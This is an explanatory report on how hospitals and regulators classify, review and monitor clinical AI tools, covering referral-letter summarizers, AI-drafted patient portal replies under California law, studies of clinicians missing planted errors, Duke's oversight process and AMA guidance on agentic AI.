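Suppose the man's two-page letter covers years of back pain, his diabetes and a recent change of tablets, and one sentence on the second page mentions tightness in his chest on the stairs since yesterday. The AI summary reads "chronic back pain, diabetes, tablets changed last week". It contains no errors but leaves out the chest tightness, and the tool does not propose a triage level. The nurse gives him level 4, where the full letter would probably have led her to level 2.

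The provider has a reasonable case that the summary is preparatory. It comes before the assessment, and the nurse still sees the man, can ask about his symptoms and can open the letter. Some of the Commission's examples are similar. A tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not on the list, and one that shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties is exempt because it only arranges existing facts.

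The summary may also be safer than having busy nurses skim the letters. Suppose 100 letters arrive each day and two contain a sentence that should change the urgency. If nurses who skim miss one such sentence in ten, a patient gets the wrong urgency level about every five days. If the summarizer omits one in 20 and the nurses read every summary properly, this happens about every ten days.

The case against the exemption is that a summarizer has to judge which details matter. If labeling a document "less useful" is a value judgment, as the Commission holds, then leaving a sentence out is surely one too. The summary also concerns one patient's case, whereas a reference to the relevant rules does not. A tool that listens to emergency calls for signs of danger and helps the call-taker classify them is high-risk in the Commission's view, even though the call-taker decides. Major omissions were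 common in the AI notes that Asgari and colleagues tested, though summarizing referral letters is a different task.

The exemption is defensible when nurses read the summary alongside the family doctor's letter, but a nurse who reads only the summary learns only those of the doctor's concerns that the tool included. It is then hard to argue that the tool has no material influence on the urgency level. Hospitals can probably find out which is happening from the record system, because it can log how often nurses open the letter. If they open 30 letters in 100, they are relying on the summary alone for the other 70.

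The exemption depends first on the use the provider intends, including what its advertising says. A vendor weakens its claim if it promises nurses that they will no longer need to read referral letters. The claim is much stronger if the vendor links each line of the summary to the letter, leaves out any comment on urgency and tells nurses to read both, although nurses may ignore the instruction.

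The possible benefit to patients doesn't settle the classification, since providers can still sell high-risk tools but must test them and disclose their accuracy. The figure of one dropped sentence in 20 is invented, and the Act's high-risk rules don't require a provider that claims the exemption to measure the real rate. The provider could test fairly cheaply whether the summaries affect triage by having nurses assign levels to a few hundred past referrals, half with the letter and half with only the summary, and comparing both groups with the levels senior clinicians chose. If the two groups did equally well, the provider would have good evidence for its exemption. If the nurses with summaries put more patients with chest pain at level 4, calling the tool preparatory would be wrong, whatever its instructions recommend.

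## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

An emergency nurse who relies on an AI summary can still examine the patient, but a patient who writes to a clinic through its website gets only a written reply and may change a dose or stay at home because of it.

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure site where patients can message their care teams, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Message volume rose by 157% during the pandemic and stayed high. In April 2023 Epic, the company behind the sepsis alert, announced a pilot of AI that drafts replies (American Society of Nephrology, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*). More than 100 health systems have since adopted such tools, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports.

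When a message arrives, the software passes it to a language model along with the hospital's instructions and parts of the patient's record, such as the last visit note and earlier messages. The model's draft reply appears next to the message in the clinician's inbox. At NYU Langone, a New York health system, clinicians could start from the draft, write from scratch or open the usual reply screen, according to NYU Stern. The patient receives a reply only after the clinician presses send.

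### Administrative, clinical or both

| What the patient writes | What a good reply needs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to move Thursday's appointment | A free slot | Administrative |
| Asks why two bills arrived | Someone who can see the account | Administrative |
| Asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner | A decision about a medicine | Clinical |
| Describes a child who is vomiting and very thirsty | A judgment about urgency | Clinical |
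| Asks to move Thursday's appointment because the new tablets make her too dizzy to drive | A free slot, and questions about the dizziness | Both |

Drafting replies to the first two messages is internal use, and drafting replies to the next two is decision-relevant. The last message looks administrative, but a draft that offers her the following Tuesday, though polite and accurate, would leave her taking the tablets for another five days.

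*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to primary care patients. The models could often draft some kinds of content, but they struggled particularly with asking patients for more information.

### What California requires

California's AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). It covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. Under the text of the law, California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), these messages must include:

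- a disclaimer that generative AI generated the message, placed prominently at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message;
- clear instructions for contacting a human.

Administrative matters such as scheduling and billing don't count as clinical information. Lawmakers added that limit while the bill was under debate (Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024)). The law also waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A doctor's or nurse's review qualifies but a receptionist's doesn't, so most portal replies that clinicians send from AI drafts need no disclaimer.

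The law thus treats human review as a substitute for disclosure. This is reasonable if the review is thorough. A doctor who has checked every sentence has made the message her own, and a label might lead the patient to distrust sound advice. But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require any record of it. In a US drug factory, by contrast, the quality unit has to formally approve or reject each procedure. A doctor who skims a draft for five seconds could claim the exemption, and the patient would take the text for her considered opinion. In one early study that Hu and colleagues summarize, patients couldn't distinguish AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages.

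The exclusion for administrative messages also leaves a gap. A reply that offers the dizzy patient a Tuesday appointment contains nothing about her health, so the law arguably requires neither a disclaimer nor a review. It would require one or the other if the reply mentioned her dizziness.

### Doctors and planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested the quality of review in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics, these were:

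- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe.

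At least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least 20%, or four doctors in 20, edited a faulty draft and still left the error in.

All the doctors in the simulation worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. They didn't know the patients, and nobody could come to harm. In an early live study that Hu and colleagues cite, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, so real doctors may be more careful, or may ignore drafts they dislike. But errors were unusually common in the simulation, at more than one draft in five, so given CIOMS's warning about rare errors, busy doctors could do even worse than these 20.

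Experiments on other medical tasks have found similar effects:

- **Mammograms.** Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews the experiment, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be carried over directly to practice.
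- **Medical questions.** In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. However, they resisted the model's wrong answers 92% of the time when no cited source supported the answer, and only 35% of the time when one did.
- **Ease of checking.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can spot a rude sentence by reading the draft, but she has to open the record to find a wrong dose.

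### The case for the drafts

The physicians in the second of these experiments also made fewer mistakes overall, which shows why supporters want clinicians to have the tools. The best evidence of this kind for patient messages comes from *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025). Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways, and other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how they had been written.

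| | Written from scratch | AI draft, edited directly | AI draft, revised by instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts that surgeons changed | Not applicable | 24% | 35% |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The AI-assisted answers also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. Surgeons wrote about 90 characters per answer from scratch and more than 330 with a draft, and some worried that they had forgotten something when they worked without one. But standard questions about one operation suit a language model well, because the answer rarely depends on the patient's record. The results would probably be less favorable in a case like that of the woman with the new tablets.

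The surgeons reviewed the drafts lightly. One tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Judging by the published averages, the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they didn't change. That is long enough to read 60 words, but it would leave little time to check a patient's record.

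In live use, clinicians don't use most drafts. At NYU Langone, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they saw between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written without one. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

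Drafts may help clinicians more by making the work less tiring than by saving time. In a 2024 study of 162 clinicians, included in Hu and colleagues' review, scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly, but reply times didn't change. In another early study, more than 90% of the nurses thought the drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone. These benefits are self-reported, but exhaustion drives clinicians out of their jobs, so a tool that eases it could be worth having even if it saves no time.

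Better drafts would help too. The best models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested cut the expected editing work by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The measure is strict because it counts any difference from one clinician's reply as work, even though a second clinician would also have written something different. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians preferred drafts from a hospital's own models to Epic's for 51 messages from cancer patients. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The researchers still considered human review necessary.

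### Of 1,000 drafts, how many errors reach patients?

Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts (3%) contain an error that could harm the patient. In an early simulation with cancer patients' messages, which Hu and colleagues summarize, about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

| | Harmful errors in the drafts clinicians use | Caught | Sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians use all 1,000 drafts | 30 | 10 | 20 |
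| Clinicians use 194 drafts, as at NYU Langone | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Both rows use the two-thirds miss rate from Biro's simulation. The second row also assumes that clinicians discard good and bad drafts equally often. If they mostly discard the bad ones, fewer than four errors get through. The row leaves out mistakes in the 806 replies clinicians write themselves. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that these mistakes could matter as much.

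The first row provides a test of California's assumption. If a clinic sent all 1,000 drafts without review and put a disclaimer on each, 30 patients would receive a harmful error. Review would cut this to 20, so disclaimers alone would do as well only if 10 of the 30 patients noticed something wrong or called the clinic. That seems unlikely, because a patient who asks about a dose usually doesn't know the right one, so the law is right to prefer review.

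However, the 20 patients whose replies contain errors that the reviewer missed receive no disclaimer and no instructions for reaching a person. Requiring both review and disclosure would help some of them, such as a parent who decides to call after learning that AI drafted the reply about a stomach bug. The drawback of disclosure seems small. In a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory group, which Hu and colleagues include, respondents were only slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had helped to write a reply. That survey used hypothetical messages, though, and a label on every message may lose its effect once patients are used to it.

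### What might improve the review

**Marking doubtful passages.** A second AI could check each draft and highlight likely errors. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a checker that compares each Stanford draft with up to five similar past exchanges. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, counting departures from clinic workflow as errors. The sample deliberately included extra drafts that an AI checker had flagged. The new checker found 64% of the broad types of error that the physician found, and 60% of its flags were correct.

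A checker like this could catch some of the errors that doctors miss. But the study didn't test whether the flags lead doctors to correct more errors, and doctors may check unflagged drafts less closely. Omissions are also hard to flag because there is no passage to mark. Adding explanations may not solve the problem. In a randomized study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

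A hospital could require an edit by disabling the send button until the clinician changes the draft. Biro's results suggest that this would do little, since at least four doctors in 20 edited each faulty draft without fixing the error. A reply that overlooks a blood clot needs an addition, but when surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and only 14 additions.

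It might be more useful to have the clinician read the patient's message and record whether it sounds urgent before the draft appears. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images before they saw the AI's advice. The advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). That rate can't be compared directly with Biro's two-thirds, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. The extra step would use up some of the 24 seconds that a draft saves.

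**Limiting the types of message.** The tool could draft only administrative replies. In an early test that Hu and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to all 20 simple administrative questions about vascular care but to only 75% of 20 complex medical questions. A person or program would still have to sort the messages, and could easily misclassify the dizzy patient's request. A cautious filter would withhold the draft whenever a message mentions a symptom or a medicine. It would often do so unnecessarily, but the clinician would then only have to write the reply. Limiting drafts this way is probably the most reliable remedy, although it gives up the longer answers that patients and surgeons rated highly.

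**Auditing sent replies.** The record system can keep the patient's message, the draft and the final reply, as Stanford's does, so a hospital can have a clinician reread some of them. As with closed side-effect reports, a random sample would miss most errors. If 20 of 1,000 replies contain errors, a sample of 100 would include about two of them. The audit would find more by concentrating on clinical replies that were sent unchanged within a few seconds. Even then, the patient may already have acted on the advice, so an audit mainly improves the next month's replies.

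A hospital could also repeat Biro's experiment with its own staff before launch, by planting errors in a test inbox and measuring the share that staff catch. Neither the drafts' error rate nor the share of drafts that clinicians edit measures this. The tutorial *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing message tools in an environment isolated from the live record.

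Primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. Reducing this workload could give them more time per message, but the evidence is mixed on whether that would improve their checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often the AI misled experts, though they made larger errors when hurried.

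The greater danger may be that managers assign doctors more work before the drafts have saved any time. A doctor who sends 20 replies a day from drafts saves about eight minutes at NYU Langone's rate. If the clinic fills those minutes with another patient, she can keep to the schedule only by trusting the drafts. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) likewise criticizes productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice.

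California lawmakers have considered putting some of this responsibility on employers. AB 1979, as amended in July 2026, would require health facilities and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs their care. The bill's author, Assembly member Bonta, argues that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which biased AI support cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62% (Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026)). The board took a neutral position on the bill, which Epic and others opposed.

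AB 1979 would still allow AI to send reminders and other messages that need no professional judgment. For clinical replies, it would go further than AB 3030, because the employer decides how many messages a doctor must answer in an hour. But it would protect only the ability to exercise judgment, which the doctors in Biro's simulation already had.

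## How a hospital classifies and monitors its AI tools

Even without a law like AB 1979, US hospitals make most decisions about AI themselves, including which tools to test, who may see their output and when to switch one off. Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has published an unusually detailed account of its process. Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including machine learning and formulas that clinicians have agreed on, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*.

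Duke calls the program Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. It is still active, and Duke Health's *News & Events* lists a March 2026 webinar on updates to its policy and practice. The detailed forms Duke has put online date from 2024, and one is labeled "draft", so some requirements may have changed since.

Suppose a hospital with 400 inpatients follows a process like Duke's. It wants software that lists each morning which patients are likely to go home the next day. Bed managers would use the list to plan admissions, and ward doctors could use it to decide whom to send home.

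One day the list has 80 names. Seventy of those patients go home, and so do ten who weren't on it. The bed managers get the 80 free beds they expected, so the forecast is perfect for them. But ten of the names are wrong, and a doctor who treats the list as advice might send home someone who isn't ready. A test that satisfies the bed managers therefore does little to show whether the list is safe for doctors to use.

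### From the request to the approval

The doctors' version has to go through the whole process. Duke handles all technology requests through a single intake and adds oversight throughout the life of any tool that uses AI, as its chief health information officer, Eric Poon, explained in *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A single intake helps with a product like this one because the department that wants it may think of it as bed-management software and never mention AI.

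The hospital then enters the tool in its inventory. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends recording the tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and the person accountable for it. Economou directs Duke's program, so the paper is partly Duke's account of its own work. For the doctors' version, the entry might name the adult wards, the doctors who may see the list and the senior doctor responsible for the tool.

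Each tool at Duke has a clinical owner, who is accountable for its use, and a model owner, who is accountable for the software. A hospital that buys a tool still needs its own model owner, and some appoint a member of the IT staff. Joyce and colleagues also want a separate governance team to review any proposal to use a tool, preferably with no members from the team proposing it.

The reviewers rate the risk by how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. If the bed managers get a bad forecast, the hospital might have to postpone an operation. If the doctors get a bad list, they might discharge a patient with an undetected infection. Some hospitals sort proposals before reviewing them. At Bryan Health, another US health system, a working group decides which proposals need a full review by five groups: clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data. Each group asks its own 12 questions.

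Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) lists substantial evidence even for tools on the fast track: a summary of the tool's value, safety, usability, fairness and regulatory standing, and a justification for any threshold the hospital chose itself. It lists detailed inputs and weights for an algorithm based on clinical rules, but a vendor's brief or other high-level document for a statistical model. Duke may therefore get the least detail about the models that are hardest to check, presumably because vendors won't disclose more.

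Local validation can be fairly modest. Duke Health (2024) suggests testing the tool on a small, representative group of patients, for example by reviewing their records. For bed managers, the hospital can test the discharge list by checking whether the patients on it went home the next day. Doctors need to know whether the patients were well enough to go, and discharge dates don't always show this, because some patients stay an extra day when nobody can collect them and a few leave too early. To test the list for doctors, the hospital would have to ask clinicians to judge from the records who was ready.

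The second of four phases in Duke's framework is a silent run, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Stanford's health system ran 12 models silently on live records, each predicting a laboratory test result. *DEPLOYR*, which describes the work, concludes that hospitals need this step because performance on live data varies.

*Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* explains that Duke's committee then decides using standard criteria, which the university wrote to make its reviews more objective. According to Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024), the committee may also require a research protocol approved by an ethics board before anyone uses the tool on patients. The document's list of evidence includes a model fact sheet that users can open. In Duke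 University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Economou says "we do not move forward" if the answers about a tool aren't clear or if it creates more risk than benefit.

### What the bed managers' version can skip

If only bed managers see the list, the hospital can do much less checking. It could compare a month of forecasts with the number of beds that actually became free, and let the head of patient flow approve the tool. It could reasonably skip the review of patient records, the silent run and the full committee.

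Duke's rule applies to algorithms that "may impact patient care", which is broad enough to include software that affects how many patients a hospital can admit. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes another large health system that applied the same oversight to its sepsis model and to a tool for adjusting staffing to emergency-department crowding.

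In any case, the bed managers' version should keep its inventory entry, a named owner and a check on vendor updates. These take little effort, and without them the hospital is unlikely to notice when the tool is no longer used only internally.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Duke monitors harm from AI through the system its staff already use for patient-safety reports. The system has an AI flag, which VA's system lacked. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI program and the tool's two owners join the usual investigation. They record the cause, severity and remedy, even if nobody was harmed. Duke keeps other complaints, such as a tool that fits poorly into staff workflow, in a separate file, and its committees can follow the trends on dashboards.

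The flag, like the category that VA plans to add, helps only if someone realizes that AI was involved, so the hospital also needs measurements that don't depend on anyone noticing.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure of the discharge list, because doctors who act on the list help make its predictions come true, as they can with a sepsis alert. Readmissions are more informative. Suppose 10% of discharged patients normally return within 30 days, and the list raises this to 13%. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need to follow about 850 discharges to detect the change. At 80 discharges a day, that takes about 11 days, plus 30 more to see whether the last patients return.

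Joyce and colleagues recommend choosing such thresholds before launch, along with a plan for pausing the tool and working without it. *AEGIS*, which proposes a competing framework, includes a comparison that describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review with no stated method for detecting drift. That may not reflect Duke's current practice, but a committee that looks at figures every few months will react slowly. AEGIS uses automatic thresholds to approve a model, approve it conditionally, send it for clinical review or reject it. This is faster, but an automatic check of the discharge list's accuracy would have shown an improvement.

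Someone also needs the authority to act. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, said hospitals should settle who has it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes the authority to override a tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to decide that it is safe to restart. For the discharge list, any doctor could ignore a name, the clinical owner could suspend the list on every ward, and the governance team could decide when to bring it back. If the clinical owner could also restart it alone, the person who asked for the tool would be judging whether its problems were over.

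Some withdrawals have nothing to do with errors. The health system with the staffing tool uses "retirement" only for applications it no longer needs, and had retired two. A hospital that counted retirements together with withdrawals for errors might think its tools were failing when it had only replaced them.

### When an internal tool becomes decision-relevant

Suppose the hospital bought only the bed managers' version. Several changes could make it decision-relevant without anyone planning it.

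| What changes | Example | How the hospital could notice | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Ward doctors get access to the list | Access logs | Clinical or business owner |
| Output enters the record | A nurse copies "home Thursday" into a patient's notes | A search of the notes for the tool's wording | Clinical or business owner |
| New feature | The vendor adds the label "ready to go home" next to each name | The vendor's release notes | Technology owner |
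| Vendor update | A new version changes the threshold and lists more patients | A retest on stored cases | Technology owner |
| A lost check | Bed managers stop phoning the wards to confirm the names | Conversations with users | Clinical or business owner |

Copying the software's output into the patient record is probably the easiest change to overlook. The nurse knows that "home Thursday" came from the software, but the doctor who reads the note that evening may take it for a colleague's judgment because the note, like VA's untagged notes, doesn't show its source.

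A vendor update can change a tool without making it decision-relevant. If the new version lists more patients and only bed managers see it, the hospital needs to retest the forecast but not reclassify the tool. Adding a label that reads "ready to go home" would be a reason to reclassify it, because the label is a claim about a patient's health that a bed manager has no use for. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to ask vendors to disclose updates, particularly when they add AI to an existing product. Such a product may have entered the hospital years ago as ordinary software and never had an AI review.

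Duke's teams fill in forms for any planned change to a model's inputs, interface, recommended thresholds or the decisions it is meant to support, since each could affect which regulations apply. But if doctors start looking at the bed managers' screen, the software hasn't changed, so nobody fills in a form. Joyce and colleagues recommend tracking how staff use each tool, retraining them where necessary and removing access for serious misuse.

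If the share of listed patients who go home rises from 70 in 80 to 76 in 80 and the software hasn't changed, the wards may have started to act on the list, though the rise could easily pass for good news. The hospital may also just have improved its patient transport, so the owner would have to ask.

The owner who discovers the new use should be able to stop it the same day, for example by withdrawing the doctors' access, and should tell the governance team. The team then decides whether the new use is worth a full review. This shouldn't take too long, because if doctors find the list useful, some will phone the bed managers to ask what is on it, and the clinical use will continue without appearing in the access logs.

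The full review may be quicker than for a new tool. If the hospital stored each morning's list, it already has months of predictions that no doctor had seen, which amounts to a silent run, and it can check them against the patients' records. Lists from after the doctors gained access are less useful, because the doctors may have made some of the predictions come true.

General-purpose chatbots need a different kind of entry, since each user decides what to do with them. Joyce and colleagues make the team that introduces such a tool responsible for defining its range of uses and testing it across that range. VA gave staff its chatbots without doing this for clinical use. A hospital's entry might permit meeting minutes and staff emails but exclude anything that goes into a patient's record. It would then be easier to recognize that a colleague who pastes a chatbot's summary into a record has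 gone beyond the approved use.

### The Joint Commission and CHAI documents

A hospital can base its process on the seven-element guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The table condenses the summaries by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and in *New guidance on responsible use of AI*.

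| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance structures | Set up a group with clinical, IT, legal and safety expertise that reports to the board |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Control access to data, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care |
| Data security and data use protections | Encrypt data, limit access, and restrict what others may do with exported data |
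| Ongoing quality monitoring | Ask vendors for test results, and keep testing after launch |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | Share events confidentially with an independent organization |
| Risk and bias assessment | Check whether the tool was developed and tested for patients like the hospital's own |
| Education and training | Train staff for their roles and explain each tool's limits |

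The guidance is voluntary. The most relevant passage for the discharge list, in the fourth element, ties the amount of monitoring to how close a tool is to decisions about patient care. That supports light monitoring when bed managers use the list and much closer monitoring when doctors use it. The hospital still has to decide how close the tool is to those decisions.

In June 2026 CHAI followed with governance playbooks that more than 100 healthcare organizations helped develop. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects: policy, structure, resources, management throughout a tool's life, risk and impact assessment, data, outside suppliers and training. The chapter on suppliers should matter most to hospitals that buy all their AI.

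The Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification a week later. It is open to hospitals and health systems, including small rural facilities known as critical access hospitals. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Reviewers may check, for example, whether a hospital has written down which uses of AI it permits and prohibits, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

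The Joint Commission certifies organizations, not tools, so a certified hospital can still have a poor sepsis alert, and a vendor can't use a customer's certificate to claim that its product has passed. Certification should make the hospital more likely to notice that the alert is poor, but it is too new for anyone to have shown this.

### How many hospitals test their tools

*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, published in the medical journal JAMA, cites an early 2025 survey in which 61% of US hospitals that used AI had tested it for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. At least 17% had therefore checked accuracy but not bias. Such a hospital could know that its discharge list is right for 88% of patients overall without knowing whether it is much worse for patients who don't speak English. The survey predates the Joint Commission's guidance, so more hospitals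 may test now. Its figures don't measure how thorough the tests were.

Small hospitals have the most difficulty classifying and monitoring their AI tools. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are rural and have little money to spare. They are more likely to buy finished products and trust the vendor, and they may be unable to audit those products for bias.

They also have fewer patients to learn from. A hospital that discharges 100 people a month would need more than eight months to detect the rise in readmissions that the 400-bed hospital can detect from 11 days of discharges. More staff or a better policy wouldn't shorten that time, but pooling results with other hospitals would. Ten such hospitals using the same tool would together need less than a month of discharges, if their patients were similar. Joyce and colleagues describe a working example, the American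 College of Radiology's data registry, which automatically collects results for certain AI tools from participating organizations and reports back to each of them.

The JAMA article also questions whether thousands of hospitals should do the same work separately. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't have to examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does this for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for everyone. The Biden administration supported the idea, while the Trump administration opposes it, and critics worry that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the largest vendors. Their concern about who runs the laboratories is fair, but it isn't a reason to give up on shared testing. Hospitals would still need to do some local testing, since the sepsis results differed so much between them.

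### AI that acts on its own, and who answers for harm

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, released a framework for using "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks itself, in clinical work. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework isn't binding, according to Kallur's summary in the National Law Review.

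Suppose the vendor of the discharge list adds an agent that books transport for each listed patient and cancels their blood tests for the next day. The AMA's framework lists four questions for the hospital to answer.

1. **What does the AI do?** Booking transport is administrative, but canceling a blood test is a clinical decision.
2. **What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?** An unnecessary ambulance costs some money. A missing blood test could hide a kidney problem in a patient who stays after all.
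3. **What may it do, and under what conditions?** The hospital could let it book transport freely and require a doctor's approval for every canceled test.
4. **Who is responsible?** The answer should depend on who had the authority, the control, the knowledge of the risk and the ability to prevent harm.

The AMA wants hospitals and doctors to return to the second and third questions often, as evidence accumulates. This suits agents better than a single label of "internal" or "clinical", because one agent can do both kinds of task. It also lets a hospital widen an agent's permissions gradually. The risk is that staff start approving canceled tests without reviewing them, and the hospital then mistakes a year of those approvals for evidence that the agent performed well.

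The fourth question also comes up in an AMA issue brief, described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that doctors, developers and healthcare organizations each have distinct responsibilities, and that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of a tool's development and use is outside their control. The AMA has an obvious interest in this position, but Biro's experiment with planted errors in AI-drafted messages supports it.

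The brief doesn't change the law, although other guidance may influence it. US courts judge doctors and hospitals by a standard of reasonable care, and according to the JAMA article, they will probably consider Joint Commission and CHAI recommendations when they do. A doctor could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for testing the tool. A small hospital that couldn't afford to follow the guidance would be in a difficult position, though a court might consider its resources.

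The FDA has begun to look for better evidence on what happens after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. In November 2026 Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that it was looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's network for reporting medical device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them.

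The project could help small hospitals most, because they could use evidence that others collect. But it covers medical devices, so it would probably exclude the bed managers' version of the discharge list and many documentation tools. Hospitals would still have to evaluate unregulated software themselves.

### Slow committees and voluntary rules

Committees can take a long time to review a useful tool. If a sepsis alert would get antibiotics to patients sooner, a six-month review can harm patients in ways the committee's minutes don't record. Staff who are tired of waiting may also turn to a public chatbot. Reviews also take considerable work. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee* reports that the committee had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some of them subject to a pilot. No committee could give each of the hundreds of uses in VA's inventory the attention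 it can give each of 20 models.

Sorting proposals before full review, as Bryan Health does, removes much of the work. Suppose a hospital receives 100 proposals a year and a full review takes 20 hours of staff time. Reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. If staff instead spend an hour sorting each proposal and send only 25 to full review, the total falls to 600 hours. Sorting will miss some risky tools, so the hospital should recheck a few of the other 75 each year, starting with those whose users have changed. Committees can also act quickly when it matters, as Michigan's did when it switched off its sepsis alert at the start of the pandemic.

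The complaint that the rules are weak is harder to answer, because a hospital can ignore the guidance, skip the certification and go on buying AI. The hospitals that apply for certification are likely to be those that already have a committee. Published advice is also thinnest on the period after launch, when hospitals most need it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* found that earlier governance frameworks lacked data from actual use. It describes a single program that combined experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and costs for one health-record agent.

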